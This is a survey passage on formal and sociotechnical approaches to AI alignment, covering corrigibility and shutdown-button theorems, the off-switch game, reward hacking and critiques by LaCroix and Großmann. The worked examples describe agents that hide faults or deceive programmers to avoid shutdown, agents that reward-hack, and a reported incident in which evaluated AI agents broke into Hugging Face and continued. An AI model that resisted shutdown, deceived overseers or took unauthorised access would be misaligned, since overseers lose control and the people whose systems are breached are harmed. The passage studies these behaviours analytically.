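Critics have several replies. Watson and colleagues admit that few people hold either narrative in its strong form, and the best-known critical papers do not. Selbst and colleagues want better models as well as fewer of them, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose new diagrams of social categories. Officials can also follow the advice "Do not use this," as the order against Rite Aid shows. Wang and colleagues' case against predictive optimization is among the harshest criticisms in the field, yet Watson and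 colleagues praise it for its narrow target and checkable claims.

Young and colleagues would object to the demand for constructive criticism itself. In their view, companies already absorb criticism by turning it into design changes they find acceptable, so a conference that rewards only usable suggestions will favour those that threaten nobody's business. They want FAccT to make room for activists and open disagreement. Their warning about who decides what counts as useful is fair, but it does little to help a regulator write a rule.

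Watson and colleagues argue that the people affected should help choose which kind of fairness matters and how much accuracy to give up for it. New York's law shows how difficult that is to arrange. Its drafters hoped published audits would let job applicants avoid biased tools, but employers decided whether they had an audit to publish.

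## Formal and agent-theoretic approaches to alignment and their limit theorems

Early research on AI alignment, like early research on fairness, produced mathematical definitions and then proofs that some of them were impossible to satisfy. But a fairness criterion applies to a set of scores or decisions, while the agent-theoretic approach models whatever makes the decisions.

An agent, in this sense, has a set of actions to choose from, a probability for each outcome that an action might have, and a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. It takes the action a with the highest expected utility:

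E(U | a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

If one route earns a delivery robot 10 with 90% probability and nothing otherwise, and another always earns it 8, the robot takes the first, which earns 9 on average. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, extends this model to many steps. At each step the agent acts, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward, set by a reward function R. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and its value J(π) is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards discounted.

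Formal work on agents can clarify a concept, prove a guarantee or supply a metric. Clarifying a concept means replacing a vague word with conditions precise enough to expose a gap or a contradiction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied an agent with a shutdown button for this purpose, and did not expect anyone to use their method to build a real button. A guarantee is a proof that an agent will behave in a certain way if some assumptions hold, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions. A metric is a quantity that can be calculated for a real system, such as a false positive rate. Agent theory has been better at clarifying concepts and proving guarantees than at supplying metrics, because many of its quantities depend on a "true" utility function that nobody can write down.

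### An agent with a shutdown button

Whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually achieve more of it while it is running. A capable enough planner therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. They set five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button:

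1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this payoff can be too low or too high. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 to it, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. At a cost of 1, the agent could hide a fault, which cuts the chance to 10%, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utilities are then:

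| Payoff for shutting down | Work honestly | Hide a fault | Misbehave on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down has no payoff, hiding the fault earns the agent 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, so it deceives its programmers to stay on. If the payoff is 20, it misbehaves so that they will switch it off. Honest work is the best choice only if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks towards 10 as manipulation becomes easier.

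A programmer can't set the payoff to a fixed 10, because the value of the agent's work changes as it acts and learns. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, a technique that keeps adjusting the payoff so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent shuts down on command and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But it also will not give up any utility to ensure that the machines it builds shut down when the button is pressed, so it fails the fourth requirement.

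The agent also has a reason to press its own shutdown button after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails, so its expected payoff is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. When the agent is shut down, its adjusted payoff equals what it would expect if nobody had pressed the button, which is now 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

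Soares and colleagues left the problem open. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later presented agents that satisfy all five requirements and a sixth, but it also mentions an agent that provably meets the requirements and is still less corrigible than one would like. The requirements made corrigibility much clearer but did not fully define it.

### Uncertainty about the human's goal

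Another approach is to leave the agent unsure of what it should maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants and is known only to the human. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns from what the human does.

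Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating what one would do alone is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. If the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely and assumes that the human is working as if alone, it infers that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth only 45.9. The human would do better to make one of each, as long as the robot understands this to mean that both are about equally valuable. The robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50, so the human would give up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

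*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow or block it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and chooses sensibly, waiting is worth 7 on average, because the human will block the action if it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

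The incentive disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good, or if the human makes too many mistakes. In this example, the robot does better by acting at once if the human chooses wrongly more than 30% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Their guarantee also assumes that the robot is uncertain in the right way. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines that the true reward for an action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error and gave the robot 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty robot calculates a positive reward for either value of θ, so an order to shut down doesn't change its decision to act. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is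 1, the human loses 50. These cases add an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs the gains from the other cases because the human can never gain more than 2.

Programmers could hard-code the robot to obey, which makes the average outcome positive in Carey's example. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the states in which the button works. The objection is serious because people most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake they did not foresee, and the guarantee assumes they have made no such mistake.

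### Reward hacking

A faulty robot maximises a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets more of the proxy reward by doing worse on the true one. For example, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two reward functions are a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

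J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no two such policies, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

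| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to decide between the attic and nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only the first three policies, the proxy is not hackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking. It ranks the attic and the kitchen differently when the owner ranks them equally, and it ranks cleaning the kitchen equal to doing nothing when the owner does not. Adding the coin toss makes the proxy hackable, because the proxy ranks it above cleaning the kitchen and the owner ranks it below.

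Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Therefore, no useful simplification of the true reward is safe in this strict sense.

The reason is that a policy's value is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state (with later visits discounted), since the value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and the full set of stochastic policies always contains two policies that differ by such a change. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies with very little randomness. With a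 finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, unless all the policies behave identically.

This does not mean that every proxy will lead to hacking. The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to be found in training. Even a proxy that rewards a robot for washing dishes counts as hackable if the robot could solve climate change, since the proxy would rank that enormous good below washing dishes. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest versions that ignore small differences or weight each reversal by how likely training is to produce it.

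*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but compares only two policies, the optimal policy under its repaired reward and a reference policy. Unhackability then means that the optimal policy cannot score higher than the reference on the repaired reward while scoring lower on the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker, but it is useful to a developer considering that policy.

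### Whose values count

These models assume a single human, or at least a single true reward. When people disagree, someone has to combine their preferences. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can do all of the following: work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

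Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem, partly because designers may be able to compare how strongly different people feel. Arrow's rankings leave this out. Eckersley relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others. One of them involves four kinds of population:

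- A: 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each
- B: 1,000 people with a welfare of 101 and a million with a welfare of 1
- C: 1,001,000 people with a welfare of 2
- D: 1,001,000 people with a welfare of 3

B seems at least as good as A, because the first 1,000 people are better off and the others have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it is equal and most people are better off. Arrhenius's condition requires only that this hold for some large enough number of extra people, and the example assumes that a million is enough. D is better than C because everyone is better off. But many people think that A, in which everyone is very happy, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including D. These judgements form a circle, so no consistent ranking can satisfy them all.

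The theorem assumes that the system must rank every pair of populations and that all four principles are binding. Eckersley recommends dropping the first assumption and making the objective uncertain. A system that can leave comparisons open must leave at least two of the four open, because any three would settle the fourth. If the system uses probabilities instead, the four principles' chances of being violated must add up to at least 100%, because any consistent ranking violates at least one of them. At least one principle must therefore have a 25% chance or more of being violated. For a circle of n comparisons, that minimum is 1/n.

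Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. But the circle above depends on adding a million people, so it has little bearing on a risk score for existing defendants, which Eckersley gives as one application. It is more relevant to a system that helps decide who will exist. An uncertain system still needs a way to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests asking a supervisor, choosing at random or doing nothing, among other options, and admits that none is ideal.

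Developers of language models face more ordinary disagreements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model without moving too far from its original behaviour. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no RLHF system can have all three of the following properties:

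- Representativeness: the estimated value of the system's behaviour is within ε of the average value that the whole population places on it.
- Tractability: the data and computation required grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- Robustness: the average value stays above a chosen minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ when attackers interfere or conditions change.

The paper assumes a very large, diverse population and a very wide range of possible attacks. It claims that for ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, the number of operations must grow as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions of context. With 50 dimensions, that is over a million billion. The main text states this bound without deriving it, and the paper acknowledges that its "complexity sketches" rely on worst-case reasoning.

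Sahoo and colleagues worry that training erases minority views, but their definition of representativeness also fails to capture this problem. Suppose 90% of people give a system's behaviour a value of 1 and the other 10% give it 0. An estimate of 0.9 is then perfectly representative by their definition, even though the system does nothing for the minority. Such an average is also not hard to estimate for one fixed system. A random sample of about 18,500 people would give an estimate within 0.01 of it with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Training involves many possible systems and contexts, so a proof might yet show that the resources needed grow explosively, but Sahoo and colleagues do not supply one. They are more persuasive about current practice, in which developers often rely on a few thousand comparisons from people with similar backgrounds.

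### From a limit theorem to a narrower target

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) proves limits for a more general model. N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives until, for each objective, their estimates of its value differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The agents may start with different beliefs, but they are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and want to agree. Real people and machines lack these advantages, so anything resource-intensive in this model should be resource-intensive in practice too.

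In the worst case, the number of bits the agents must exchange is at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

For one person and one AI with five objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is only about 130 bits, ignoring a constant factor. It becomes a barrier only when M, the number of objectives, is huge. If a task has 30 yes-or-no features and people want a separate objective for every combination, M is over a billion. With some further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the resources needed also grow in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. For agents with limited computing power that learn from samples, they can grow exponentially in that number. Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI with all human values is intractable, and that no one can rule out reward hacking everywhere in a large environment.

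The lower bounds apply to alignment if alignment requires at least this much agreement. Agreement does not guarantee alignment, since two agents can agree on a wrong estimate, and an AI can know what a person values without acting on it.

The practical lesson that Nayebi draws is to align AI with a few objectives on which most people can agree. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five. In order of priority, the agent should wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible side effects, and do its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum,

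U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

with weights that prevent it from trading safety for success at the task. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective and acting without permission scores −1, so waiting is worth 14 points more. The most the agent could gain by acting is 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on side effects and 2 on the task, or 13 in total. Waiting leaves the off switch as it was, so the agent waits.

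Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round satisfies every requirement of Soares and colleagues except the one about new agents, which a further theorem covers over many rounds. Unlike the off-switch game result, this holds even if the human often makes mistakes, because the agent is rewarded for waiting whether or not the human's decision is informative. The single-round result is also less surprising because the utility function includes deference from the start.

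Soares and colleagues had already criticised designs of this kind. They argued that if an agent has a reason to deceive people, penalising deception gives it a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception does not cover. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's truthfulness objective checks only whether each statement is true, so an agent could satisfy it while misleading people with a selection of true statements. The objectives on the off switch and side effects may catch some of these cases, but only if they measure the right things.

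A developer would have to learn the objectives from data. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning, but the single-round proof assumes that the learned utility's error is bounded in every possible situation, which is hard to check for a neural network. Nayebi accepts that good data coverage and generalisation remain unsolved, and also proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent that attackers might have modified, whether it will ever violate the requirements. Auditors can, however, check efficiently for violations over a limited period.

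A corrigible agent can also do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility does not imply a net benefit to humans, and that a net benefit does not imply corrigibility. The framework guarantees a net benefit only if overseers switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself is not harmful on average. Who should have the authority to shut the agent down is a question for governance accounts of alignment.

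### Designing rules for disagreement

People who agree that a system should have an off switch may still disagree about how it should allocate kidneys or answer a controversial question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for combining people's preferences in such cases. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. Under this assumption, a set of numbers called the model's impact captures how the model's choices affect everyone's welfare. Welfare is linear in these numbers, so a designer can use standard optimisation methods to find the model that best meets a chosen goal.

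In this example, a model makes one choice between answers A and B. Xavier prefers A by 6 units, while Yasmin and Zoe each prefer B by 2. The table shows how much each person gains or loses compared with a random choice.

| Rule | Chance of A | Xavier | Yasmin | Zoe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 100% | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | 33% | −1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
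| Maximise the total, with no one losing more than 0.5 | 75% | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Maximising total welfare gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Yasmin claims to prefer B by 5 units, the model will choose B. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person, is strategyproof because only the direction of a preference counts. It therefore ignores how much more the answer matters to Xavier. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit in the worst case, though it was moderate in their data.

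Older theorems showed that, when people can have a wide enough range of preferences, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming linear preferences, which allows other rules, such as a separate vote on each question. They also show that standard RLHF has the same average effect on welfare as answering each question as a randomly chosen labeller would, provided the training questions match those the model later receives.

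They tested the rules on human choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. In the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, maximising total welfare, standard RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random answers would have. A limit on individual losses protected these people but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

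These rules work only as well as the measurements behind them. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate the strength of a person's preferences from the consistency of that person's choices. When the model maximises total welfare, someone who chooses consistently therefore counts for more than someone who wavers, even if both care equally. A designer also has to decide how much loss is acceptable, and the mathematics shows only what would be given up under each limit.

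### From agent theory to trained models

Agent theory no longer dominates alignment research. When Soares and colleagues wrote about corrigibility in 2015, no AI system could plan to prevent its own shutdown, so researchers had to rely mostly on theoretical models of such systems. Today they can put a trained language model in a situation where it could deceive its overseers or avoid shutdown, and observe what it does.

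Language models also fit the older theory poorly. Developers train them on text and human feedback instead of writing a utility function, and nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network what it maximises, if anything. A theorem about utility-maximising agents may still be a useful warning, but it is hard to tell whether a given model meets its assumptions.

Experiments on reward hacking give some idea of how often it occurs, which the theorem does not, though they cannot show that a proxy is safe in an untested setting. Skalse and colleagues, who called for extensive empirical work, cite a 2022 study by Pan and co-authors that deliberately built imperfect reward functions for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In 2025, Nayebi wrote that much of the alignment literature dealt with the specifics of current systems, such as how to stop users from talking a language model out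 of its restrictions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, employed Soares and two of his co-authors and funded Carey's study. For years it was the main centre of agent theory, but in 2020 it reported that its main line of research, which was largely unpublished, had not met its hopes. In a strategy update in January 2024, it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before companies built AI more capable than humans, and they wanted governments to agree to stop that development. They had not decided that mathematics was the wrong way to study alignment.

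## Sociotechnical accounts of AI alignment

Other critics, several of them from fairness research, think alignment research has a fault that neither better theorems nor better training would fix. Their claims differ and call for different responses. A critic who objects that researchers leave society out of their models may still want better models, while one who thinks alignment can never be solved would put the effort elsewhere.

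### The abstraction traps in AI safety

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) applies the five abstraction traps to fair machine learning, AI safety and human-in-the-loop autonomy. It treats AI safety as mainly the study of aligning advanced systems. Human-in-the-loop autonomy deals with robots and other automated systems that work around people. Fair machine learning grew up around the danger of inequality, AI safety around extinction, and human-in-the-loop autonomy around accidents.

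| Trap | Finding for AI safety | Example or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The field tries to avoid it by asking how a badly chosen objective could cause a catastrophe | A general description of the field |
| Portability | None specific to safety | Treating loans like pretrial detention, from fairness research |
| Formalism | The field is likely to fall into it, as are the other two | People may judge reliability by how predictable a system is, not by a proof |
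| Ripple effect | The field considers such effects, but in a "narrowly formal manner" | Research on self-driving cars |
| Solutionism | None specific to safety | European data protection law |

The finding about formalism has the most support. Andrus and colleagues point out that formal safety work often assumes perfectly rational agents, as economists do. They cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as work that borrows from game theory. In its paperclip example, one mistaken assumption about the human was enough to make the robot produce the wrong items.

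The rest of Andrus and colleagues' argument is weak. Their self-driving car example is about engineers who model a car's effects on traffic without asking whether such cars should dominate transport, and it fits the field of autonomy better than safety. They also wrote before ChatGPT, and they describe a young field with no conference of its own, occupied with forecasts, value learning and thought experiments about robots that make paperclips. That description fits poorly with researchers who now train and test language models. Their proposed remedy has aged better. They would send graduate students into something like a medical or legal clinic, to work for long periods with the people a system affects.

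*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by four of the five authors, compares the fields' attitudes to failure. Fairness researchers expect systems to fail, partly because people disagree about what fairness is, so they want decisions that people can contest. Safety researchers try to guarantee in advance that a system will be beneficial, and if it is not, their only recourse is to switch it off. With consumer drones, a safety researcher might forecast how a swarm could misread human goals, while a fairness researcher might ask whom the cameras misidentify and might reject surveillance drones altogether.

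The contrast is exaggerated, because corrigibility researchers start by expecting programmers to make mistakes. But the shutdown models mostly leave out who should be allowed to press the button, which a fairness researcher would want to know early.

### What companies have reason to build

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, brought the criticism to a wider audience with *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal *Science*. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson judged the dominant technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers.

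Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. If they are right, a model that does exactly what its owner wants offers no protection from the owner. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already argued that safety requires public deliberation and formal channels for dissent.

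The word "sociotechnical" has spread to government. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites Lazar and Nelson alongside two government sources that use the word, the American standards agency and the British government's plan for its AI Safety Institute. Their use of it is weak evidence that either government acts differently.

Jessica Dai's essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) sets out the commercial side of the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest (or truthful) by comparing pairs of answers. People judged the pairs for ChatGPT, and an AI judged them for Claude. Dai compares this to a focus group. It produces a chatbot that customers like, but its answers may only sound good. She asked both systems to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Each described a shy, studious girl called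 Mei who chafed at her parents' expectations, which suggests that training a chatbot to avoid slurs can leave stereotypes in place.

One prompt is weak evidence about a model, and a method that pleases customers may also make a product safer. Dai concedes that alignment research is worth doing and could reduce real harm, and that many people who fear extinction criticise the companies on the same grounds. Her remaining claim about incentives is that a company can more easily specify values that make a chatbot useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and can more easily average people's judgements than deal seriously with their disagreements. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* similarly argues that people need to negotiate safety criteria in the setting where they use a system.

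Dai also argues that every story of an AI catastrophe depends on an earlier decision to let algorithms control something important. On this view, societies can prevent disaster by refusing to hand over that control, however capable the models are.

### The Stanford workshop

In November 2023 Lazar co-organised a two-day workshop at Stanford for AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports widespread agreement that RLHF (training on human feedback) has limits as a way to align models with human interests. Many participants thought it intervened too late in a model's development. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on the abstraction traps comparison, listed some of the method's assumptions, including that people's preferences stay the same over time and in every context.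 Outsiders find these assumptions hard to check because companies keep most of their reward models secret.

Participants also wanted a wider range of people to work on safety. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, had a formal argument for this. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that, under certain assumptions, an optimiser that ignores some of the things a person values can eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off. The argument could apply equally if the ignored values belonged to different people.

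Suppose 900 cars an hour must cross a town by three streets, with 300 on each, and residents care only about the traffic outside their own homes. A navigation app that counts complaints only from the first two streets will send every car down the third, leaving residents there worse off than before, with three times as much traffic. The argument assumes that the things people value are independent. If jams on the third street backed up into the other two, the app could reduce the complaints it counts by sending fewer cars there. Some participants therefore questioned how well the result applies to real systems.

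They had more trouble deciding whose views should count and who should collect them. Google DeepMind had held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United States, and the resulting rules for a language model differed from those that developers had written. Participants asked whether a company could give its own product democratic legitimacy, especially when its researchers still drafted the rules. They also asked whether the choice of groups should have included the white working class.

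Anthropic asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on them. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's, and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. But the project kept only principles with enough support, a rule that may favour majorities.

Some participants worried that formal modelling could replace an idea such as intersectionality with an oversimplified formula before researchers understood the idea. They still agreed that simulations could help researchers study social risks.

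People who attend such a workshop probably favour cooperation already. Müller and Spielkamp are more doubtful about it in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If a theorist assigns a 1% chance to extinction and counts trillions of future lives, the expected loss outweighs any present harm. Müller and Spielkamp think such calculations make guesses look more precise than they are, and that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while this way of reasoning dominates. The Stanford workshop is some evidence to the contrary. Their objection also does not apply to alignment researchers who worry about the next ten years and have no view about trillions of future people.

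### Aligned enough, for whom?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, a FAccT paper, turns this kind of criticism into a general theory. He borrows the principal–agent model from economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent whose aims or information may differ from the principal's. When the agent is an AI system, misalignment can arise along three axes:

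- Objectives: the system's formal objective is a poor stand-in for what the principal wants.
- Information: the principal cannot observe, check or predict what the system does well enough.
- Principals: the people who build, use or live with the system want different things.

In predictive policing, for example, the stated goal is less crime, but the software learns from arrests. The residents it affects most have the least access to it and the least power to correct it. LaCroix's argument has five steps:

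1. A system can fail along one axis even when the other two are in order.
2. An improvement along one axis can make another worse. Consulting more people, for instance, makes an objective harder to write down.
3. A complex system is therefore aligned only to some degree and for some people.
4. Institutions decide which objective a system has, who may inspect it and whose interests prevail, and they have to revisit these choices as circumstances change.
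5. Alignment is therefore something to govern continually, and not a technical problem that anyone could solve.

ChatGPT is a useful test of LaCroix's three axes because LaCroix does not use it as a worked example. Suppose a user wants help with a pseudoscientific theory. On the objectives axis, the system learned from people's comparisons of answers, and people may prefer answers that say they are right. On the information axis, the user cannot see the reward model or tell praise from a real assessment. On the principals axis, the user wants encouragement, OpenAI wants to keep a customer, and the user's family may want the chatbot to disagree.

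The first four steps fit this case well. An engineer could train the model to contradict users more often, but someone would still have to decide how often a company may override what its customers believe. LaCroix is right that no training method can make that decision.

The argument shows that engineering is not enough for alignment, but it does not establish its final step, that governance is the larger part. A regulator who ordered OpenAI to reduce flattery would depend on engineers to find a way to do it, and without one the order would achieve nothing. LaCroix himself says that his account complements technical work, and his list of governance tools includes auditing and interpretability standards.

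LaCroix says that AI systems have no values of their own, only objectives that people programmed. But a trained model can behave well on its training examples and pursue a different goal in new situations. He places this problem on the information axis, which is also an awkward fit. Better information would help overseers notice the wrong goal, but they would still need a way to change it.

LaCroix also claims that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is "impossible in principle". He argues that anyone who could measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective could use that measurement to build a better proxy. This rules out a complete measure, but a partial one can still be useful. Obermeyer and colleagues had no formula for medical need, but they used other evidence about patients' health to work out how to improve the tool that predicted costs.

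LaCroix's scaling hypothesis is that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow task that scientists can define precisely. But AlphaFold differs from a chatbot in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters. Predictive policing also has a narrow task, yet LaCroix considers it badly misaligned.

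### Großmann's case against solving alignment

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes three claims and argues that success at one stage would not guarantee success at the next.

Großmann begins by claiming that alignment is not well defined. If every harmful result counts as misalignment, the word explains nothing. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, it would have done what its makers wanted, and harm from language models decades later should not count as misalignment on its part. Researchers therefore have to define the target in advance, but people's values conflict and change, and AI systems may help to change them. Großmann calls this last problem performative target shift, after performative prediction. If daily use of chatbots makes people more willing to let machines act alone, an unchanged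 system could pass a test that it would once have failed.

One proposal is to align AI with principles that come from a fair process, even if people still disagree about values. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the correct values, but argues that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. LaCroix adds that a fair process would not fix faulty proxies or secrecy. Still, defining a fair process may be easier than agreeing on values, since people who disagree about taxes can accept the result of the same election.

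Some cases of misalignment are clear without any theory of values. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents recognised the attack as unintended and carried on. The incident also weakens Jessica Dai's argument, because the agents took access that nobody had decided to give them.

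Großmann next claims that alignment is unsolvable in general, even with a well-defined target. Checking whether a neural network meets a safety requirement for every possible input can take an impractical amount of computation, and for systems that can run any program, no procedure always gives the right answer. Monitoring misses some harmful behaviour, and training relies on proxies that a model may exploit. Rare failures also add up, since a chatbot that fails once in ten million requests will fail 100 times a day if it receives a billion requests a day.

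He concedes that narrow, well-specified tasks may be solvable, that the results about checking concern the worst case, and that many applications do not need perfection. "Not solvable" therefore means that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. This claim is much weaker than the title suggests, and engineers rarely have such a guarantee for any complicated technology. The lack of a guarantee matters more when a single failure could be disastrous, such as helping someone build a weapon, than when failures are only a nuisance, such as a hundred bad recipes a day.

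The final claim is that aligned systems can still cause harm together. Suppose 50,000 people each ask an AI assistant to write an objection to a planning decision. Every assistant does what its user wants, but the planning office receives more post than it can read. Großmann also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built teams of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The teams met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He acknowledges that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, which fits his concern about groups, though that agent was not aligned.

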